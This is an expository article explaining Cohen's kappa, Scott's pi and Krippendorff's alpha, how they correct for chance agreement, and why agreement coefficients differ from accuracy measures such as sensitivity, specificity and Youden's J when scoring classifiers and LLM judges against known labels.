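# Cohen's Kappa, Scott's Pi and Krippendorff's Alpha: What They Measure and Why They Are Poor Measures of a Classifier's Accuracy

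## Agreement between raters and accuracy against the truth

Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha measure how much raters agree when they sort the same items into categories. A rater can be a person, such as a student coding newspaper articles or a psychiatrist making diagnoses, or a computer program. Each coefficient adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. William Scott published pi in 1955, Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 and Klaus Krippendorff published alpha in 1970, all for research in which the correct categories are not known. Computer scientists later began to use the same coefficients to score classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, against labels they take to be correct. The two uses look similar because both start from a table of the same shape.

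### Two tables that look alike

Suppose two raters read 100 utterances from a set of dialogues and mark each one as a statement or as a request for information. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey from 2008, use these made-up counts:

| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
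| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on the 20 utterances that both call statements and the 50 that both call requests, so their observed agreement, the share of items they put in the same category, is 70%. If the raters swap names, the two off-diagonal counts, 20 and 10, change places, but the observed agreement remains 70%. People make such a table to learn whether two raters agree, and for that question the raters have equal standing.

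The next table has the same layout and real numbers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write about judges, meaning classifiers (usually language models) that label the output of other models. One of their judges looked for violations in 1,000 items whose correct labels the researchers already had:

| | Truly a violation | Truly no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 63 (true positives, TP) | 133 (false positives, FP) | 196 |
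| Judge: no violation | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 784 (true negatives, TN) | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion matrix. Its columns hold the ground truth, the labels that count as correct, and "positive" means the class the user is looking for, here violations. The question is now whether the judge is right, so every disagreement is the judge's mistake, whereas in the dialogue table nobody could say which rater was wrong. The off-diagonal cells count two kinds of mistake, 133 false alarms and 20 missed violations. A team screening for dangerous output will worry about the missed violations, while a team that pays people to review every flag may care more about the false alarms.

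The second table differs from the first because the researcher treats the labels in its columns as correct. Those labels often come from people too. If the researcher stopped trusting them, the table would compare two raters, and the question would again be how much they agree.

Any formula written for the first table can also be computed from the second. Whether a measure of agreement between two raters also measures how good a classifier is depends on what "chance" means when the true labels replace one rater's, and on how common the positive class is.

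### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent raters who follow the same instructions produce the same labels, and validity is the degree to which those labels measure what they are supposed to measure. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but only indirect evidence of validity.

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) lists stability, reproducibility and accuracy as kinds of reliability. Krippendorff defines them in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a later text for users of a document analysis program. Labels are stable if raters give the same ones when they code the same documents again, reproducible if different raters working separately from the same instructions give the same ones, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. Krippendorff ranks evidence of accuracy above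 the other two but still recommends measuring reproducibility, because trusted standards rarely exist and a project that had one would have little need of raters. This is a good reason to measure agreement when there is no trusted standard, but it doesn't apply when there is one.

Hayes and Krippendorff also attach conditions to the recommendation. They want the raters to work independently, follow common instructions, judge something close to a random sample of the material, and be the kind of people a later researcher could find elsewhere. Krippendorff warns that recruiting raters among close acquaintances, or letting raters settle doubtful cases by discussion, raises agreement without making the data more reproducible.

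If every item has one right category, then at least one of two raters is wrong wherever they differ, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. The raters in the dialogue example differ on 30 utterances in 100, so at least one of them must be wrong on 15 or more. Agreement does not show that the raters are right, because on the other 70 utterances they may both be right or both be wrong. Artstein and Poesio make this point about witnesses, noting that two observers of an event "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong."

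*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, roughly 3,100 of them. On 99.87% of those, they chose the same wrong option. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. Someone comparing only the two models' answers to these questions would find almost complete agreement, even though every answer was wrong. This pair is extreme, but across all pairs, when both models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, and more accurate models made more similar errors.

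Consistency across repeated runs can mislead in the same way. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people put test questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its tries for 77% of the entries. That majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Across all the models and tests, consistency was only weakly correlated with correctness.

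Raters may agree because they see the same thing or because they share a blind spot, and Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that agreement statistics alone cannot distinguish the two. In their study, five language models and three people scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the models' scores correlated with one another at 0.356 and the people's at 0.357, so the two groups looked equally reliable, but the correlation between models and people was 0.207. On a checkable criterion, whether the answer met the task's constraints, that figure rose to 0.418, against 0.474 among the people. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, brought in clinicians, reasoning that agreement among model judges shows reliability but not validity. The four model judges credited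 between 66% and 84% of 50 medical answers with handling missing information properly, while the stricter of two independent clinicians credited 52%.

### Measures that compare labels with the truth

Once there is a ground truth, a researcher can skip the inference from agreement and count errors. The usual measures all come from the four cells of the confusion matrix. These are their values for the judge above, with n for the number of items:

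| Measure | Definition | Value for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (p) | Share of items that are truly positive: (TP + FN) / n | 83 / 1,000 = 8.3% |
| Flag rate (q) | Share of items that the classifier labels positive: (TP + FP) / n | 196 / 1,000 = 19.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of items with the correct label: (TP + TN) / n | 847 / 1,000 = 84.7% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true positives that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) | 63 / 83 = 75.9% |
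| Specificity | Share of true negatives that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) | 784 / 917 = 85.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly positive: TP / (TP + FP) | 63 / 196 = 32.1% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 126 / 279 = 0.45 |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.759 + 0.855 − 1 = 0.61 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (0.759 + 0.855) / 2 = 0.81 |

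Accuracy is observed agreement when one of the two raters is the truth. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the matrix, sensitivity from the 83 real violations and specificity from the 917 harmless items. Precision is calculated along a row. The judge catches three in four violations, yet two in three of its flags are false alarms because harmless items far outnumber violations. F1 is 0.45, closer to the lower of precision and sensitivity than their plain average of 0.54. It leaves out the true negatives, so it would be the same if the judge had correctly passed 78 or 78,000 harmless items instead of 784.

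Swapping the truth and the judge's labels would leave accuracy at 84.7% and F1 at 0.45, because both give a miss and a false alarm the same weight. Sensitivity would fall from 76% to 32% (the old precision), and J from 0.61 to 0.30. Like measures of agreement, then, accuracy does not depend on which labels are treated as the truth, and a score computed against the truth does not necessarily distinguish misses from false alarms.

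Precision, F1 and accuracy also depend on prevalence, which is a property of the items and not of the classifier. In an example from *Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, Remein and Wilkerson gave the Folin-Wu blood-sugar test to 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people. The test was positive for 56 of the patients and negative for 461 of the healthy people, so its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity was 90%. Its precision in the sample was 56 out of 105, or 53%, but the researchers had chosen how many diabetics to include. In a population where 1% of people have diabetes, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 8%. As long as a test behaves the same way on people with diabetes and on people without it, its sensitivity and specificity carry over from one population to another, but its precision changes with prevalence.

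Youden's J and balanced accuracy depend only on sensitivity and specificity, so they don't change with prevalence. Youden (1950) proposed J in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* as a single number for comparing imperfect medical tests. J is the difference between the share of violations the judge flags (75.9%) and the share of harmless items it flags (14.5%), or 61 points. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, which puts the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. It is also the accuracy the classifier would have if the two classes were the same size. Neither number shows how the errors are split between the classes. A test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has the same J, 0.6, as a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but a clinic screening for a deadly disease would probably prefer the first because it misses fewer cases.

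### The classifier that always answers "negative"

If 5% of 1,000 items are positive, a classifier that labels every item negative is right about all 950 negatives and wrong about all 50 positives, so its accuracy is 95%. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so J = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5. F1 is also 0, and precision is undefined because the classifier flags no items. On Collot and colleagues' 1,000 items, labeling everything negative would give an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than that of the judge that catches three violations in four.

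In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army began forecasting whether tornadoes would occur in eighteen regions of the United States. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, Finley made 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 were for a tornado. Tornadoes followed 28 of those, and another 23 came without a forecast. Overall, 96.6% of the forecasts were correct, and Finley advertised similar figures. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley's forecasts were still useful. They caught 55% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm on under 3% of the other occasions, which gives a J of 0.52, compared with 0 for always forecasting "no tornado".

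J is 0 for random guessing, whatever share of the items the classifier flags and however rare the positives are. A classifier that flags a random share q of the items flags the same share of the positives and of the negatives, so its sensitivity is q and its specificity is 1 − q, which sum to 1. Accuracy has no such fixed value for guessing. When 5% of items are positive, a classifier that flags 5% of all items at random is right 90.5% of the time.

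Raw agreement between raters has the same defect. If 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests, then two raters who assign the categories at random in those proportions will both say "statement" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the utterances and both say "request" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. As Artstein and Poesio point out, they agree on 90.5% in all, so 90% agreement on such material would be worse than chance. Scott and Cohen both proposed subtracting the agreement expected by chance, but they estimated it differently.

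## Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa, 1954 to 1960

The correction for chance came from survey research and psychology in the 1950s, where much of the work was sorting things into categories. Survey staff read free answers to open questions and assigned each one to a heading. Clinicians gave patients diagnoses. Other researchers coded speeches and newspapers, which became known as "content analysis" around 1940. Franzosi's *Content Analysis Introduction* cites two writers who noted in September 1942 that the term had spread over the previous few years, particularly through the work of the political scientist Harold Lasswell. There was no answer key, so a researcher who wanted to check the sorting had a second person sort the same items and counted how often the two matched.

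### The trouble with percentages

William Scott, of the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, complained in *Reliability of Content Analysis* (1955) that percentage agreement is "biased in favor of dimensions with a small number of categories." Two people who pick labels at random, with each label equally likely, will on average match on half the items if there are two labels, a third if there are three and a tenth if there are ten. So 60% agreement is a poor result for a scheme with two categories and a fairly good one for a scheme with ten. A researcher can also raise the percentage by merging categories, without anyone judging the items better.

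Percentage agreement also rises when one category is much more common than the others, as with the two raters who matched on 90.5% of utterances by labeling 95% of them "statement" at random. *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa*, a set of course notes from the University of York, describes a panel whose members judged cases "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The published results gave only the agreement between each pair of members, which ranged from 60% to 82.5%. If the members used the two labels equally often, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and every pair did better than that. If each member chose "appropriate" 80% of the time, guessing would produce 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the pair at 60% did worse than chance. The results don't include how often the members chose each label, so a reader cannot tell whether every pair did better than chance.

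The chi-square test was another early approach to measuring agreement, according to *Beyond kappa*, a review by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999). It is a poor measure of agreement because it detects any association between two sets of labels, including a tendency to disagree. In the dialogue example, the raters agreed on 20 statements and 50 requests and split on the other 30 utterances. Chi-square is 12.7, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If rater A had misread the instructions and reversed every label, the two raters would agree on only 30 utterances instead of 70, but chi-square would still be 12.7.

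### The formula that S, pi and kappa share

Between 1954 and 1960, researchers proposed three coefficients that subtract chance agreement from a percentage: S, pi and kappa. All three have the form

(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which the raters beat chance. The denominator is the most by which they could have beaten it, since perfect agreement is 1. If chance alone would give 50% agreement and the raters reach 70%, they have gained 20 points out of a possible 50, and the coefficient is 0.40.

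The coefficient is 1 when the raters agree on every item, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. On the York panel, the pair that agreed on 82.5% of cases would score 0.65 if chance agreement were 50% and 0.45 if it were 68%. The pair that agreed on 60% would score 0.20 and −0.25, respectively.

With a little algebra the same formula becomes

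1 − (1 − A_o) / (1 − A_e)

which is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement that occurred to the disagreement that chance would produce. In this form it is easy to see that if A_o stays the same (and is less than 1), a higher A_e always means a lower coefficient. Two researchers with the same table of labels can therefore report different coefficients only if they estimate chance differently.

To estimate chance agreement, the researcher imagines two raters who label at random and works out how often they would match. Zwick (1986), in *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement*, points out that S, pi and kappa all treat these raters as independent of each other. The probability that both say "statement" is then the product of their individual probabilities of saying it, and adding up these products over all the categories gives A_e. The random raters are only a baseline, not a description of how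 real raters behave. To calculate A_e, the researcher still has to decide how often each of them would pick each category.

### S: every category equally likely

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein gave the simplest answer in 1954 by assuming that a random rater picks every category equally often. With k categories, the chance that both raters pick a particular one is 1/k × 1/k. Summing over the k categories gives A_e = 1/k. They wrote their coefficient as S = k / (k − 1) × (A_o − 1/k), which is the shared formula with 1/k in place of A_e. The dialogue raters had two categories, so A_e is 0.5 and S is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40.

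According to Oleinik, Popova and colleagues (2013), in *On the choice of measures of reliability and validity in the content-analysis*, S came from Bennett and colleagues' effort to compare people's answers to fixed-choice questions in a mass survey with their answers on the same topics in a long interview. The two "raters" were two ways of questioning people. Each had strengths and weaknesses, so neither could serve as the truth. The researchers also had no reason to expect a particular distribution of answers, so equal shares were a natural assumption.

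Scott objected that a researcher can increase S by adding categories that nobody uses. Suppose the instructions for the dialogue study had offered a third label, "check", and neither rater had ever chosen it. The raters would still agree on the same 70 utterances, but A_e would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 and S would rise from 0.40 to 0.55. With ten categories, eight of them unused, S would be 0.67. In Scott's own example, two raters coding people's sex agree 60% of the time. S is 0.20 with two categories and 0.47 if a researcher adds two more that never apply.

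This matters because whoever writes the list of categories decides how long it is. Artstein and Poesio note that researchers in computational linguistics could raise S by designing very detailed sets of labels, as long as most of the labels almost never came up. Oleinik and colleagues defend S by arguing that this objection assumes a list of categories that matches the material perfectly. They have a point when nobody knows in advance which categories the material will need. But it is hard to accept that two studies whose coders assigned identical labels should receive different scores because one study gave its coders a longer list of options.

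### Pi: one distribution for both raters

Scott estimated chance from what the raters did. His random raters pick each category as often as it occurs in the world, and the best evidence for that rate is the labels themselves, pooled over both raters. In the dialogue example rater A called 30 utterances statements and rater B called 40 of them statements. Together they produced 200 labels, of which 70 were "statement" and 130 were "request", so the pooled shares are 0.35 and 0.65. Then

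A_e = 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545

and pi is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.341.

A category that nobody uses has a pooled share of 0 and adds nothing to A_e, so adding unused categories no longer changes the result. A_e also rises when one category is common. If the two raters had called 95% of the utterances statements, A_e would have been 0.905, compared with 0.5 for S. The sum of squared shares is smallest when all categories have equal shares, so pi is never higher than S. Unless the raters agree perfectly, the two are equal only if the labels fall evenly across the categories.

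Pooling makes sense if the raters are interchangeable. Oleinik and colleagues explain the reasoning. If one trained rater overlooks an item that belongs in a category, the other will probably catch it, so their joint labels come close to a "true" distribution that exists whether or not anyone codes the material. This is reasonable for work like Scott's, in which several trained staff members share a pile of survey answers, but less so if the raters disagree about what a category includes.

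### Kappa: a separate distribution for each rater

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, estimated chance agreement from the labels, as Scott had, but used each judge's own category rates instead of pooling the two judges' labels. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, argued that judges disagree partly by using the categories at different rates, so a model of chance should not assume that their rates are the same. For example, one psychiatrist may diagnose schizophrenia often and another rarely.

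Rater A called 30% of the utterances statements and 70% requests. For rater B the figures were 40% and 60%. So

A_e = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54

and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.348.

If rater A's 100 labels were shuffled and dealt one to each utterance, then on average 12 of A's "statement" labels would land on utterances that B called statements, and 42 of A's "request" labels would land on utterances that B called requests. That makes 54 matches and 46 mismatches. The real raters had only 30 mismatches, 16 fewer than the 46 expected by chance, so kappa is 16/46 = 0.348. Cohen also described kappa this way, as the proportion of the disagreements expected by chance that do not happen.

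| Coefficient | How often a random rater picks each category | A_e | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (1954) | Equally often | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Pi (1955) | As often as both raters did, taken together | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Kappa (1960) | As often as the rater in question did | 0.540 | 0.348 |

Here S is higher than pi and kappa because both raters used "request" more than half the time, which raises the agreement expected by chance in pi and kappa but not in S. Pi and kappa are close because the two raters used the labels in similar proportions.

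Later researchers used both approaches. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) counted 18 coefficients that adjust for chance. Nine of them estimate chance from the number of categories, as S does. Eight estimate it from the distribution of the labels, as pi and kappa do, and one uses both. Zwick writes that S "has reappeared in many guises", and Artstein and Poesio list four other names for it: C, κn, G and RE.

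People kept returning to S partly because of a complaint about pi and kappa. Suppose two psychiatrists know that about a fifth of their clinic's patients have a certain disorder, and each diagnoses it in a fifth of cases. Chance agreement under pi or kappa is then 68%. If the psychiatrists agree on 84% of patients, kappa is 0.50 while S is 0.68. Field and Hsu (2003), in *Interrater Agreement Measures*, discuss the criticism that kappa penalizes diagnosticians for agreeing about how common a disorder is, and note that the people who proposed S as an alternative meant to reward that agreement. The criticism has some force, since knowing the rate is part of a clinician's skill. But two psychiatrists who knew only the rate and picked a fifth of their patients at random would get an S of 0.36 and a kappa of about 0, though neither could tell one patient from another. The same disagreement about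 what counts as chance underlies the later dispute over low coefficients at high agreement.

### Why pi never exceeds kappa

The difference between pi and kappa is small in the dialogue example, but it always has the same sign. Take any category, and let a be the share of items that rater A puts in it and b the share that rater B puts in it. Cohen's model gives a match on that category with probability a × b. Scott's model squares the average of a and b, and

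((a + b) / 2)² = a × b + ((a − b) / 2)²

The last term is a square, so it cannot be negative, and Scott's A_e is at least as large as Cohen's. A larger A_e gives a lower coefficient, so pi is never higher than kappa. The two are equal when both raters use every category at the same rate. In the dialogue example, a and b differ by 0.10 for each of the two categories, so the extra term is 0.05² = 0.0025 for each. Scott's A_e is therefore 0.005 higher than Cohen's, at 0.545 compared with 0.540.

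The identity also means that kappa rises when two raters' label frequencies move apart while their observed agreement stays the same. The next table shows this on the dialogue example. In every row the raters agree on 20 statements and 50 requests and disagree about the other 30 utterances. The rows differ only in how many of those 30 the first rater calls statements and the second calls requests, and how many are the reverse. The second row is the original data.

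| B said "statement", A said "request" | A said "statement", B said "request" | Statements according to A | Statements according to B | Pi | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.341 | 0.348 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 0.341 | 0.368 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 0.341 | 0.400 |

Pi stays the same because the pool always holds 70 statements and 130 requests. Kappa goes up as the disagreement becomes more one-sided. In the last row, rater B calls every utterance that A calls a statement a statement too, along with 30 others, so B clearly has a looser idea of what a statement is. This systematic difference between the raters comes with the highest kappa in the table.

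Under Cohen's model of chance, two random raters who lean in different directions match less often than two who lean the same way, so 70% agreement gives them a higher kappa. This makes kappa a sensible measure of how well two clinicians' judgments line up when their different habits are taken as given. It is misleading as a guide to whether one clinician could replace the other, because in the last row replacing B with A would cut the number of statements from 50 to 20. Oleinik and colleagues suggest that kappa concerns the reliability of judgments, while Krippendorff's alpha, which uses a pooled distribution as pi does, concerns the reliability of data. Language researchers later argued over which of the two their annotation projects needed.

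Zwick recommends a more cautious procedure, in which the researcher first tests whether the two raters use the categories at the same rates. If the rates differ, the researcher can conclude from that alone that the raters agree poorly, and if they do not, pi is a suitable measure of their agreement. This seems better than relying on one number, since a difference in rates is usually worth knowing about. A clinic, for example, could act on learning that one of its psychiatrists diagnoses a disorder twice as often as another.

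Different habits do limit how high kappa can go, because raters who use the categories at different rates cannot agree on everything. Cohen worked out the maximum. In the original data rater A found 30 statements and B found 40, so the two could have matched on at most 30 statements and 60 requests. That is 90% agreement, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.54) / 0.46 = 0.78. In the last row of the table the raters matched on 20 statements and 50 requests, the most they could have, so their kappa of 0.40 is already at its maximum. A reader who sees only "kappa = 0.40" cannot tell this case from one in which two raters with the same habits disagree in both directions.

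### What Cohen claimed

Cohen set three conditions for using kappa: the items must be independent of one another, the categories must cover every item without overlapping, and the raters must work independently. The last condition concerns how the study is run and is separate from the hypothetical random raters used to calculate expected agreement. Kappa does not correct for raters who confer. Conferring raises observed agreement, but expected agreement depends only on how often each rater uses each category and may hardly change, so kappa rises.

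Cohen also wrote that kappa was for situations where there is no standard for deciding whether a judgment is correct and the researcher regards the judges as equally competent from the start. The formula fits this description because swapping the two raters leaves kappa unchanged. In the dialogue example, kappa is 0.348 in either order.

Cohen did not present kappa as a measure of how often either rater is right. In the dialogue example, kappa would be 0.348 whether rater A's labels were all correct or rater B's were.

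Cohen also did not think a kappa above 0 meant much. He explains how to test whether a kappa differs from what chance would produce, but he calls beating chance trivial, because psychologists usually expect far more of a reliable measurement. The dialogue raters pass such a test easily, with a chi-square of 12.7, but they still disagree about three utterances in ten. With enough items, almost any positive kappa will pass. Two raters who use two categories equally often and agree on 52.5% of 10,000 items have a kappa of 0.05 and a chi-square of 25. They are almost certainly not guessing at random, but their labels are unreliable.

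Cohen also limited the 1960 kappa to keep it simple. It applied only to two raters who both labeled every item, and it counted all disagreements as equally serious. A psychologist may care much more when one clinician diagnoses a psychosis and another sees a passing worry than when the two diagnose different mild anxiety disorders. To address this, Cohen published a weighted kappa in 1968, in which the researcher decides how serious each kind of disagreement is.

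## Krippendorff's alpha, from 1970

Weighted kappa still required exactly two raters who had both labeled every item, and few large coding projects meet that requirement. A team studying newspapers might employ five people and give each of them some of the articles to rate on a scale from hostile to friendly. It might also check reliability on only a few dozen articles, and pi comes out too low on small samples.

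Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the coefficient alpha by working on these problems one at a time. *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* (Krippendorff, 1992) dates the first step to 1967, with a computer program for a large study of violence on television. The program could score categories, ranks and quantities. He extended the method to any number of raters in 1970 and to missing labels in 1980.

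### Fleiss's coefficient for several raters

In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss solved one of these problems by publishing a coefficient that allows more than two raters. Three raters can partly agree on an item, so Fleiss counted the pairs of raters who agree. If two raters call an utterance a statement and the third calls it a request, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the agreement on that item is 1/3. Observed agreement is the average over all items. For expected agreement, Fleiss pooled the labels of all the raters, as Scott had done for two. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, three raters give 100 utterances a total of 300 labels, of which 90 are "statement", so expected agreement is A_e = 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.

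Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, but with two raters it equals Scott's pi, as the 2025 review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. Krippendorff suggests that Fleiss set out to extend kappa, found it difficult and extended pi instead, perhaps without noticing. Davies and Fleiss published a true extension of kappa in 1982, but people kept calling the earlier coefficient kappa, so papers that report a "kappa" for three or more raters have often calculated a form of pi.

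Fleiss's coefficient still needs the same number of labels for every item, and it counts all disagreements as equally serious. Alpha has neither limitation.

### Disagreement between pairs of labels

Krippendorff's formula starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o, the observed disagreement, is the average difference between two labels that different raters gave the same item. D_e, the expected disagreement, is the average difference between two labels picked at random from all the labels in the study, whichever items they belong to. For plain categories, the difference between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, so D_o is the share of pairs that don't match. As with pi and kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

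Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a small example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1:

| Items | Meg | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

They agree on six items out of ten. To calculate alpha, Krippendorff enters each item in a table twice, once with Meg's label first and once with Owen's first. Item 1 therefore adds one 0–1 pair and one 1–0 pair, while item 2 adds two 1–1 pairs. This produces a coincidence matrix:

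| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The total is 20, the number of labels, not the number of items. The matrix is always symmetrical, and it doesn't show which rater gave which label.

Eight of the 20 entries are mismatches, so D_o = 8/20 = 0.40. To find D_e, imagine putting all 20 labels in a bag and taking out two. The chance of getting a 0 and then a 1 is 14/20 × 6/19, and the chance of getting a 1 and then a 0 is the same. So

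D_e = 2 × (14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 0.442

and alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. Random labels in these proportions would produce 4.4 disagreements on ten items, and Meg and Owen had four, so they did barely better than chance. Five of their six agreements are on 0, the more common label. At least one of them chose 1 for five of the items, but they both chose it for only one.

The 19 in the denominator corrects for small samples. After the first label leaves the bag, 19 remain. Scott's formula in effect puts the first label back before taking the second, so a label can match itself. This slightly overstates chance agreement, so pi for Meg and Owen is only 0.048. If someone shuffled their 20 labels many times and dealt two to each item, alpha would average 0 and pi would average −0.05.

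### Several raters and missing labels

Krippendorff's second example has four raters, 12 items and five categories, numbered 1 to 5. Seven of the 48 possible labels are missing. Item 12 has only one label, which can't be compared with another, so Krippendorff leaves it out, and 40 labels on 11 items remain. On eight of those items, all the labels match. Items 2 and 8 each have three matching labels and one that differs, and on item 6 the four raters chose four different categories.

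An item with m labels has m × (m − 1) ordered pairs. Krippendorff gives each pair a weight of 1/(m − 1), so the item adds m to the coincidence matrix. Without this weighting, an item with four labels would count six times as much as an item with two, because it has 12 pairs instead of two. Item 2 has 12 pairs, each with a weight of 1/3. Six of them are mismatches, so the item adds 2 to the mismatches, as does item 8. All 12 pairs on item 6 are mismatches, so it adds 4. The mismatches total 8 out of 40, so D_o is 0.20. Two labels picked at random from the 40 would differ 78% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.78, or 0.743.

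One item can have a large effect on alpha in a sample this small. In a guide to the software package *krippendorffsalpha*, Hughes (2021) estimates a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 1.00 for this alpha and finds that leaving out item 6 would raise alpha to 0.857.

Alpha can be calculated from incomplete data, which is an advantage. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted labels at random from simulated studies with 100 items and five or ten raters. With half the labels gone, alpha was within 1% of the true value on average, while Fleiss's coefficient was off by more than 20%. To calculate Fleiss's coefficient, they had to drop every item with a missing label. If five raters each skip half the items at random, only about three items in 100 have all five labels. The simulation doesn't cover labels missing for a reason, such as raters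 skipping the hard cases. Those gaps could inflate any coefficient, since the raters would be agreeing on the easy items.

### Categories that differ by degree

For categories with an order, the researcher replaces the 0-or-1 difference with a function that makes some mismatches larger than others. For scores on an interval scale, such as temperatures, the function squares the gap between the two numbers, so 1 and 4 differ by 9. For ranks, Krippendorff counts the labels between the two ranks, plus half of the labels at each of those ranks, and squares the total. The example with four raters has nine 1s, thirteen 2s and ten 3s, so the difference between 1 and 3 is the square of 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5, or about 506.

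Krippendorff calculates alpha for the same 40 labels in each way:

| Type of category | Difference between 1 and 2 | Difference between 1 and 4 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (names) | 1 | 1 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal (ranks) | 121 | 900 | 0.815 |
| Interval (quantities) | 1 | 9 | 0.849 |

Alpha depends only on the ratio of D_o to D_e, so the large numbers in the ordinal row do not themselves raise it. Alpha rises because three quarters of the mismatches are between neighboring values, compared with about half of the mismatches that chance would produce. The interval version treats mismatches between close values as minor.

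Which value is right depends on what the numbers stand for. If they are codes for the topics of newspaper articles, the gap between 1 and 4 means nothing and only 0.743 makes sense. The choice can matter much more than it does in this example. Hayes and Krippendorff had five raters judge from newspaper articles whether a political challenger was a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the four categories were treated as ranks and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated names. The ordinal version is clearly right for that scale, but a reader who saw only 0.48 would get a very different idea of how well the raters agreed.

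For interval data, Artstein and Poesio show that alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance of scores within items to the variance of all the scores. According to Hughes, under a standard statistical model this is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. Two doctors will therefore get a higher alpha when they score a varied group of patients than when they score patients who are all alike, even if their errors are the same size.

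A researcher can also invent a difference function, as long as identical labels differ by 0. Artstein and Poesio use the labels "statement", "request" and "check" as an example. Confusing a statement with a request counts as a full disagreement, and confusing either with a check counts as half. This weighting raises the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.82. Artstein and Poesio warn that where no natural measure of difference exists, several defensible choices can give different alphas for the same data, which makes the values hard to interpret. Krippendorff suggests comparing the versions to learn how the raters understood the scale. This comparison is useful, but a researcher who then reports the highest value has chosen the difference function for its result.

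With two categories, only one kind of mismatch is possible. Its size cancels out of D_o / D_e, so every difference function gives the same alpha.

### Why alpha is almost the same as pi

For two raters and plain categories, D_o is 1 − A_o, as in pi. D_e differs from Scott's 1 − A_e only because of the correction for small samples. If n is the total number of labels, which is twice the number of items,

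D_e = (1 − A_e) × n / (n − 1)

Putting this into the formula for alpha gives

alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / n

For Meg and Owen, n is 20, so alpha is 0.048 + 0.952/20 = 0.095. In the dialogue example, with 100 utterances and 200 labels, pi is 0.341 and alpha is 0.344. With 1,000 utterances in the same proportions, both would be 0.341 to three decimal places. As long as pi is not negative, alpha exceeds it by at most 1/n, which is 0.0005 for 1,000 items with two labels each.

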